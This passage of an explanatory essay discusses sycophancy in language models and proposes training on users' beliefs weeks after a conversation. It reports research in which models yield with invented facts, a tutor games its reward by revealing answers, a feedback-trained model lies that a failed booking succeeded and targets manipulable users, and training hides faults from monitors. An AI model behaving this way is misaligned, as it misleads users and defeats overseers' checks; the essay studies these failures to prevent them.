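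Reasoning helped five of the six models, some greatly, but with it Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched about twice as often when the suggestion came from the user. So a developer can't assume that adding reasoning will help a particular model.

When models did yield, their reasoning could make the wrong answer look better supported. Feng and colleagues examined such cases in the three models whose internals they could inspect. Most often, the reasoning supported a different answer, or none, and then abruptly switched to the user's. Less often, the model made a calculation error or invented a fact that led to the user's answer. The researchers call such justifications deceptive. That may be too strong for a sudden change of answer, which an attentive reader could spot, but an invented fact is harder to catch. If a model gave the mother a fluent but false explanation of why June is the right month,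 she could end up more confident about June than if the model had just agreed.

The researchers also tracked how strongly each model leaned towards the user's answer as its reasoning progressed. The lean often changed, so the outcome wasn't fixed when the model read the question. When reasoning corrected an answer that would otherwise have been wrong, the text usually didn't mention the user's suggestion. That omission doesn't lower a test score, but it leaves out the explicit refutation that the user may need.

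Every suggested answer in this experiment was wrong, so it can't measure over-correction directly, but one result hints at it. Five of the six models also became less likely to switch when their first answer had been wrong. Rejecting those suggestions was correct, but the pattern would also fit a model that reasons its way to keeping its first answer, whether or not that answer is right.

### When the effect wears off

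A method that works for one reply may stop working later in a conversation. Some of the evidence comes from tests with delusional users, whose beliefs are harder to deal with than a mistake about the seasons. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) describes simulated conversations in which eight models tended to go along with delusions and offered safety advice in only about a third of the turns where it was relevant.

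Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, tried to interrupt this pattern, mostly with Claude Haiku 5.5. He told the model to be honest, had it assess its own conduct, or told it that its replies had made the user more confident. The model explicitly pushed back after each intervention, but within a few turns it was affirming the claims again, once the simulated user returned to them. It could criticise the same claims correctly when shown them outside the conversation.

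Luthra suspects, but hasn't tested, that the model goes back to agreeing because it agreed earlier. If so, developers would do better to prevent the first agreeable reply than to correct later ones. His experiment was small and used simulated users, but it gives a good reason to test these methods over many turns. For example, the effect of a single "Wait a minute" might not last until the mother asks "Are you sure?" a second time.

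### Training with and without the user's opinion

Training could make the change more durable without lengthening replies. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) describes an early attempt with Google's PaLM models, which would agree with obviously wrong sums if the user did, even when they could identify the sums as wrong without the user's opinion. The researchers generated training examples in which a claim's truth was independent of the user's opinion, so the correct response stayed the same whether the user agreed or disagreed with the claim. After this training, the models repeated users' opinions less and stopped following incorrect ones.

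The method worked best when the researchers first removed claims whose truth the model didn't know. This is plausibly because a model can learn to rely on its own knowledge only where it has some, and training on an unfamiliar claim would reward a guess.

A newer approach, consistency training, doesn't need anyone to supply the right answers. The model answers a question without the user's opinion, and then learns to give the same answer when the opinion is there. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives the example of finding the largest number that divides both 56 and 21. The model should answer 7 even if the user writes "I think" it is 14. In the version that trains on replies, the quantity to minimise is

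loss = −ln π(y | question with the user's opinion)

where y is the original model's reply to the question without the opinion, and π is the probability that the model in training gives to that reply. Another version works on activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. It reduces the distance between the activations for the two prompts.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compares training on replies with training on activations. The two methods reduced sycophancy by similar amounts, according to *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026). Training on replies gave better protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety rules. Training on activations had almost no effect on how often the model refused harmless requests. Both methods let developers generate examples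 from the current model, so the data doesn't go out of date.

#### What perfect consistency would cost

Taken literally, the aim is for the user's opinion to make no difference:

P(answer | question, user's opinion) = P(answer | question)

This is right only if the user's opinion is not evidence. The mother's claim about June is almost no evidence, but the resident's statement that her town's bridge opened in 1931 is some evidence, and a perfectly consistent model would give it no weight.

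The choice of training examples could make this worse. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) pairs each multiple-choice question with a user who promotes a wrong option. If users in the training data are always wrong, a model can do well by learning to avoid whatever they suggest. Including users who are right, and users who supply real evidence, would remove that shortcut. When a user supplies evidence, the developer would also need a different target answer, because the model should no longer be trained to copy the answer it gives without that evidence.

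Consistency training also copies the model's existing faults. If the original model answers that the Earth is nearest the Sun in June, it will learn to keep giving that answer when an astronomer corrects it. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* argues more generally that this kind of training can worsen bad behaviour a model already has.

A less obvious drawback is that the model may learn to correct misconceptions without explicitly refuting them. Suppose the developer removes the mother's theory from her message, leaving a request for an activity about the seasons. The model would probably explain the Earth's tilt and never mention distance. If it were trained to give that reply to her original message, it would avoid agreeing with her, but it also wouldn't say, "You wrote that summer comes because the Earth is nearer the Sun, but that is wrong." It would have learned to write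 the equivalent of the control text in the refutation experiments. Researchers could check for this by counting explicit refutations before and after training, and by testing the model with open-ended requests as well as multiple-choice questions.

#### Newer versions

In on-policy consistency training, the model learns from its own replies to messages containing the user's wrong opinion, instead of copying finished answers. A copy of the model that sees only the question acts as the teacher, and training moves each reply towards what the teacher would have written. The model practises on the mistakes it actually makes, which should help with reasoning that starts well and then drifts towards the user's view. However, training still gives the user's opinion no weight, because the teacher never sees it.

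The paper on rate matching deals with obfuscation, where training hides a fault instead of removing it. If a question includes no user opinion, reasoning about it can't mention one. A model that learns to imitate such reasoning might stop writing "the user thinks it's 14" but still lean towards 14. Anyone checking its reasoning for sycophancy would then find fewer signs of it.

### Rewards and written rules

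Developers can also use a reward that directly targets sycophancy. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of how tag questions affect 106 models, cites a document that describes both the withdrawal of the April 2025 GPT-4o update and the later use of such a reward. The reward has to distinguish agreement with false claims from agreement with true ones, because penalising all agreement would train a stubborn model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia propose a penalty that would make this distinction.

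The same applies to the written principles that some developers use to guide training. A principle can be as short as "Do not be sycophantic." As an instruction, this has helped some models, made Llama 4 Scout worse, and left others less open to good evidence. It doesn't specify when a model should change its mind. A more useful rule would have the model revise an answer when the user gives it a reason to, keep the answer when she merely repeats herself, and tell her plainly when her claim is false.

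Developers could test such a rule with pairs of similar messages. The model should correct the mother if she writes that the Earth is nearest the Sun during the European summer, but not if she writes that it is nearest during the Australian summer, which is true. A model that has only learned to object whenever someone mentions distance and summer together will wrongly correct the second message.

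## Lasting correction as a training target

A model can learn to give in less and still leave the mother believing that summer happens because the Earth is closer to the Sun. If developers reward only features of the reply, what she believes a month later has no effect on training. To change that, developers would need a different training target, meaning the quantity that training is set up to increase.

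There are at least five candidates:

| Target | What it measures | How a model could score well without helping |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the verdict | Whether the model calls a claim false when asked | Stay silent when the user doesn't ask |
| Rubric for the reply | Whether the reply states the error, rejects it and explains | "Correct" errors the user never made |
| Rating after the consequences | What the user thinks of the reply once she knows how things turned out | Steer her away from anything that would expose a mistake |
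| Simulated learner's gain | Whether another model answers better afterwards | Give away the answer |
| Real users' delayed tests | What people believe and can apply weeks later | Coach people for the test |

### Verdicts and rubrics

A verdict is the easiest thing to reward, because a program can compare it with an answer key. But it covers only the first of the four steps between a model's knowledge and a user's lasting belief, and models that can produce the right answer often leave it out of their replies.

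A rubric comes closer to rewarding lasting correction. A judge model could give the reply one point for stating the mother's claim, one for saying it is wrong and one for explaining the tilt. Such replies help on average, but the benefit of refutation varies so much that some will work no better than a plain explanation. The rubric would score those as highly as the replies that work better.

Research on AI tutors shows how easily rubric scores can change. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) reports a benchmark in which a judge model scores maths tutors from 0 to 1 on qualities such as rigour. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4.8 what the rubric contained, its score for rigour rose from 0.48 to 0.92. It may have become a better tutor, but the score can't establish this because the judge graded the tutor's conduct and the researchers didn't test any pupils.

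People also disagree about what counts as good teaching. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, asked two university students to grade tutors' replies with a six-item rubric, and their overall scores correlated at only 0.15. *PEARL* (2026) describes a broader reward that covers correctness, teaching process and emotional support over a whole dialogue. This reward is probably harder to satisfy with a stock formula, but it still scores the dialogue and doesn't measure what a person learned.

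### Ratings given after the consequences

A user who rates a reply immediately is partly predicting how useful it will be, and the reply can influence that prediction. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing raters the outcome first. Waiting for real outcomes is slow, so a model simulates them, a method called hindsight simulation. In the paper's main example, a shopper asks a chatbot for a television with 8K resolution and buys one. The shopper rates the chatbot only after the simulation reveals whether the television has 8K. The simulated outcome depends on the television's actual features, not on the chatbot's description, so exaggeration no longer earns a better rating.

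Liang and colleagues trained chatbots with simulated shoppers, then tested two of them with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. They scored each decision −1 if the product lacked the required feature and 0 if the person bought nothing. If the product was suitable, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
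|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People made much better decisions with the second chatbot, but immediate ratings gave a developer no reason to prefer it. The purchases were imaginary and the chatbots' answers were written in advance, but the result is still good evidence that the timing of a rating affects what a model learns.

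The method suits shopping better than misconceptions. A shopper soon discovers that a television lacks 8K, but the mother may never discover that she taught thirty children the wrong explanation. If the lesson was fun, she might still give the reply that agreed with her five out of five a month later. A developer could show her the right answer before she rates the reply, but her rating would then depend on whether she accepted that answer, so it would be simpler to test what she believes.

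### Tutors trained on simulated learners

Testing people is slow, so researchers usually train tutor models on simulated learners. The tutor talks to a second model that plays a student. The student then takes a test, and the tutor's reward depends on the result.

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small tutor on 10,000 maths problems in this way. After each conversation, the simulated student tried the same problem again several times, with the conversation still in front of it. The reward was

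reward = share of attempts correct − λ × (1 if a judge model rejected the teaching, otherwise 0)

The judges rejected conversations in which the tutor gave away the answer or was otherwise unhelpful, and λ set the size of the penalty.

| Tutor | Rise in student's success rate | Conversations that gave away the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| Trained with λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
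| Trained with λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

The tutor trained without a penalty learned to raise its reward by telling the student the answer. It had the largest gain in the table, so a developer who looked only at the reward would have chosen it.

Scarlatos and colleagues trained a tutor, rewarding it for both its rubric score and the predicted chance that the student's next answer would be correct. That predicted chance averaged 0.65 for the trained tutor's replies and 0.49 for GPT-4o's. The improvement came mainly from asking easier questions. When a student miscalculated the profit on some strawberries, GPT-4o explained half the solution and asked for the total, while the trained tutor asked what $50 divided by 2 was. Breaking a problem into steps can be good teaching, but trivial questions also raise the predicted chance of a correct answer, so that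 measure can't be used to tell the two apart.

Macina and colleagues changed the test. They built 8,671 pairs of problems, each with a version to discuss and a version with different numbers or a different story. The simulated student took the test on the second version and could see only its own side of the conversation. The tutor's reward depended on the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved:

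gain = (success rate after − success rate before) / (1 − success rate before)

If the rate rises from 40% to 70%, the gain is 0.5. The tutor earned this reward only if a judge found that it had said nothing false and hadn't revealed the solution. Otherwise it received a fixed penalty.

Removing those two conditions hardly changed the student's gain (from 0.25 to 0.23), but the share of conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution rose from 31% to 61%. The new test neither rewarded nor penalized giving away the solution, so training did not discourage it. These results come from one training run per version of a small model, so the exact figures could easily differ in another run.

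A maths tutor shouldn't give away the answer, but refuting the mother's misconception requires telling her that the Earth is nearest the Sun in January. A developer could therefore drop the penalty for giving the answer, and keep the new test problem and the rule against false statements. Hiding the tutor's words also suits this case, because the mother probably won't have the chat in front of her a month later.

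The tutor also stopped asking students to work independently, which helps only over several problems. Likewise, a target measured at the end of one conversation would not reward a model for quizzing the mother next week, though a quiz might keep her old belief from returning. *Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education* (2026) describes a vocabulary tutor trained for a longer period, with a reward that included retention. Its 1,000 simulated learners, based on study records from the app MaiMemo, practised for 28 days and then took a test on 1,000 words. The vocabulary tutor did better than a version without the retention reward. But learning a new word usually fills a gap in knowledge rather than replacing a false theory.

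### Do simulated learners have misconceptions?

A simulated learner is useful for this purpose only if it holds on to a misconception roughly as a person would. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, gave seven models a maths problem and a wrong answer, told them to play the student who had given it, and then gave them one of three kinds of feedback. Suppose the student has added ½ and ¼ by adding the tops and the bottoms. Targeted feedback says to find a common denominator, misaligned feedback addresses a different error, and generic feedback says only that the answer is wrong. The score is

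selective flip score = T − (M + G) / 2

where T, M and G are the shares of cases in which the student switches to the right answer after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback. A student who switches only after targeted feedback scores 1, and one who always switches scores 0.

GPT-OSS-120B switched in 96%, 94% and 93% of cases on one set of problems and scored about 0.02. Llama 3.1 8B, which played the student in both tutoring experiments that penalized giving away answers, scored 0.09. The models seem to have solved the problem from scratch once told that something was wrong. The prompts didn't name the misconception, which made the task harder, but models that first wrote out reasoning consistent with it abandoned it about as readily.

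Training on examples of selective behaviour raised one small model's score by 0.555. However, it is an assumption that the ideal student changes her mind only after targeted feedback. Real students sometimes find their own mistakes when a teacher says "try again", so a score of 1 may be no more realistic than a score of 0.

In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained simulators on the records of 60 real learners of chess, English and maths. In chess, a simulator predicted its player's move 51% of the time, compared with 23% when GPT-5.4 simulated the player. Expert raters preferred a chess tutor trained with one of these simulators to one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. The experts rated the tutor's advice, so this doesn't show that players improved.

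Yang and colleagues also measured how often a simulator gave the corrected answer after a tutor's guidance. Their simulator did so 91% of the time in chess. But a simulator that accepted every correction would score 100% on this measure and 0 on the selective flip score. For chess and maths, a model wrote the guidance afterwards, so we don't know how the real learners would have responded to it.

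It may be hard to build a simulator that is wrong in only one way. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained to reproduce a student's misconception became worse at solving problems correctly. People, by contrast, often hold a misconception alongside many true beliefs. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a simulator's errors can be superficial departures from expert reasoning rather than stable misconceptions.

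Forgetting probably causes much belief regression, but a student model whose weights stay fixed during the tutor's training doesn't forget a conversation over a month. The developer would also have to build in a rate of forgetting taken from studies of people. Simulated learners could still help developers discard poor replies cheaply, but they can't yet show that a correction will last.

### Testing people later

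No published model appears to have been trained on the accuracy of people's beliefs days or weeks after a conversation, though developers may have tried this privately. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues write that a delayed test of transfer is the true measure of learning, but they leave that test to future work.

Such a target has to count true beliefs lost as well as false beliefs corrected. It could be written as

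target = w × c − λ × (1 − w) × m

Here w is the share of users who hold the false belief at the start, c is the share of those users who hold the right belief on the delayed test, and m is the share of initially right users who are wrong on that test. The weight λ is the harm of losing a true belief relative to the benefit of correcting a false one.

Suppose 100 users mention a claim, 30 of them are wrong about it, and λ is 1. Under policy X, the model objects freely, correcting 60% of the wrong users and misleading 15% of the right ones. Under policy Y, it objects only when it is fairly sure, correcting 45% of the wrong users and misleading 2% of the right ones.

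| | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs corrected, of 30 | 18 | 13.5 |
| True beliefs lost, of 70 | 10.5 | 1.4 |
| Net | 7.5 | 12.1 |

Y does better overall because most users were right to begin with. A test that included only users who were wrong would favour X, as would many sycophancy tests. At these rates, X would do better overall only if more than 46% of users were wrong, or if losing a true belief counted less than half as much as correcting a false one.

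When λ is 1, the net figure is the rise in the number of users who are right, from 70 to 77.5 with X and to 82.1 with Y. A developer who assigned users to policies at random could therefore rank the policies from the delayed test alone. A pre-test would still make the comparison more precise and show how many true beliefs users lost under each policy.

Some people would change their minds without the model's help. If 10% of the wrong users would have found the right answer anyway and 1% of the right users would have given it up, the net figure with no intervention would be 3 − 0.7, or 2.3. Subtracting this from the two policies' net figures leaves 5.2 and 9.8. Their order stays the same, but a policy with a net figure of 2 would be slightly worse than no intervention. The developer therefore needs a comparison group, such as users who receive a reply that doesn't address the claim.

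The delayed test should include a transfer question, such as the one about a tilted planet with a round orbit. The developer could also ask how sure people are and reward a fall in squared error. If the mother's confidence in the distance theory drops from 90% to 60%, her squared error falls from 0.81 to 0.36, even though she would still be marked wrong. Bo and colleagues' corrective chatbot mainly changed confidence, so counting only right and wrong answers could leave out much of the benefit of similar corrections.

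### Delayed results are scarce and noisy

Under policy Y, only about 15 of 100 users change from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The other 85 conversations would earn a reward of zero, whether the replies were good or bad. Reinforcement learning compares far more than two ways of replying, but even for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between X and Y at the usual significance level, a developer would need delayed tests from about 1,200 users per policy, or about 900 if the analysis also used a pre-test.

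One answer is to test a sample of users and train a reward model to predict their test results from the conversations. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did something similar for immediate changes of opinion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, they used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model to predict how far a reply would shift a person's political opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 percentage points to the persuasive effect of two open models, but only about 0.6 points on average to that of models from leading developers. The approach is feasible, but the gains may be small even with a lot of data, and predicting beliefs a month later is presumably harder.

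People who drop out could also distort the results. Most users of a chat product would probably ignore a quiz about the seasons. If a model annoyed the users it had failed to correct, fewer of them would return and its average score would rise. Choosing whom to test before the conversation starts, and counting anyone who doesn't respond as unchanged, would reduce the reward for driving those users away.

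### Does rewarding belief change reward persuasion?

The same experiments show that making a chatbot more persuasive can make it less accurate. Almost 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with chatbots instructed to argue for an assigned position. Selecting replies for persuasiveness lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points in the open models. Telling a chatbot to concentrate on facts and evidence made it more persuasive, but often less accurate. With that instruction, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In a follow-up with GPT-4o, 36–42% of the shift in opinion remained after a month, so testing only whether a change of opinion lasts wouldn't distinguish correction from persuasion.

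Hackenburg and colleagues rewarded movement towards whichever position the chatbot had to defend. The two-sided target rewards movement towards the truth and penalises movement away from it, which removes the most obvious danger. But it covers only the beliefs the developer tests. For example, a model could persuade the mother that tilt causes the seasons by telling her that the Earth's distance from the Sun never changes, which would give her a new misconception that the test doesn't detect.

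A developer could deal with this by giving no reward to any reply that contains a false claim, as Macina and colleagues did with their tutor, and by including a few questions on related facts. Penalizing false claims might not make the model much less persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

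There is also direct evidence that instructing models to be truthful favours accurate beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss with AI a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Models allowed to lie could raise belief as well as lower it. People trusted AI more after a conversation that promoted the theory than after one that argued against it, so their trust would have been a poor safeguard. Instructing the model to provide only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies.

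A model can also manipulate people without making a false claim. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model on simulated users' approval. When a booking tool failed in one setting, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. The lie earned approval because the user gave feedback before discovering that there was no booking. A delayed test would remove that particular incentive.

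Training on delayed beliefs wouldn't prevent all manipulation. Williams and colleagues found that when only 2% of the simulated users were easy to manipulate, the model learned to recognise them and behaved well with nearly everyone else. A model trained on delayed beliefs might learn which users give way under pressure, and bully only them into the right answer. Those users' test results would look excellent. Using judge models to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others, and standard tests of sycophancy often failed to detect it. A developer would need to examine results for different groups of users and have people read some of the conversations.

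### When the model is wrong

This target requires someone to know which beliefs are true. If the model marked its own answers, a user who adopted one of its errors would count as a success. The answer key has to come from outside the model, and it may still contain mistakes, as both texts in Broughton and colleagues' experiment did. Training on a key with mistakes would reward the model for spreading them.

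Outside training, the model has no key and must decide how sure it needs to be before it corrects someone. Let q be the probability that the user's claim is false, and suppose that a direct correction is equally likely to change her mind whether she is right or wrong. Correcting her raises the expected target if

q > λ × (1 − q), or equivalently q > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ at 1, the model should correct any claim that it thinks is more than 50% likely to be false. This threshold rises to 75% with λ at 3 and 90% with λ at 9. A developer might choose a high λ for medicine because talking a user out of a true belief about a dose could be dangerous, although leaving a false one in place could be just as bad. Below the threshold, the model could ask for the user's source or say that the claim needs checking. The model should correct the mother's claim about June at any of these settings, but it may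 not be confident enough to correct the resident's date for the bridge.

This rule works only if the model's probabilities are roughly right. A model that assigns 95% probability to its answers but is correct 70% of the time will mislead many people, so the developer has to include users who were right from the start.

### When the user didn't ask

Correcting the mother's misconception serves her own purpose, since she wants to teach the class why summer happens. Some people will object that she asked for an activity and that a model should not change her beliefs as well. But the correction takes two or three sentences, and she still gets an activity.

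Other cases are less clear. Someone who wants a birthday poem might mention that her son arrived in July, "when the Earth is closest to the Sun". The target as written would reward the model for correcting her, even if that spoiled the poem. A novelist may want a character to believe that summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun. Developers could limit the target to false claims that would make the reply misleading or defeat the user's purpose, and let people turn other corrections off. They could also set a minimum level of user approval and give no reward for exceeding it, so that training doesn't encourage flattery but still penalizes a model that people find unbearable.

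The delayed test also needs users' consent, and people who agree to a quiz a month later may be more curious than those who decline.

A larger worry is that a company would be measuring and adjusting the beliefs of millions of people, and the same system would work just as well with an answer key written by a government or an advertiser. If the company kept to checkable facts and published the key, outsiders could see what it is rewarding, though they would still have to trust that it uses the published version.

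### Which parts rest on evidence

A developer who wanted to build this would have good grounds for some choices and would have to guess at others:

| Design choice | Basis |
|---|---|
| Include users who start out right | Strong: methods that reduce yielding also make some models reject good corrections |
| Don't rely on immediate ratings | Strong for shopping advice; plausible for misconceptions |
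| Give no reward for a reply with a false claim | Good: experiments on persuasion and conspiracy theories |
| Ask transfer questions the model hasn't seen | Moderate: simulated students, and classroom evidence that people can repeat an answer they don't understand |
| Test after about a month | Moderate: many corrections fade by then, but nobody knows the best interval |
| Use simulated learners only to screen replies | Moderate: most abandon misconceptions too easily |
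| Predict delayed beliefs from the conversation | Conjecture: researchers have done this only for immediate opinions |
| Expect the training to carry over to new topics | Conjecture |
| Set λ and decide when to correct unasked | Value judgements that evidence can inform but not settle |

The conjectures could be tested without training a chat model. A developer could have an existing model write a dozen replies to each user. It could then send some users the reply that a reward model predicts will most improve the accuracy of their beliefs a month later, and send the others the reply that raters would like best. If the first group did no better when tested a month later, there would be little reason to spend money on the full training.
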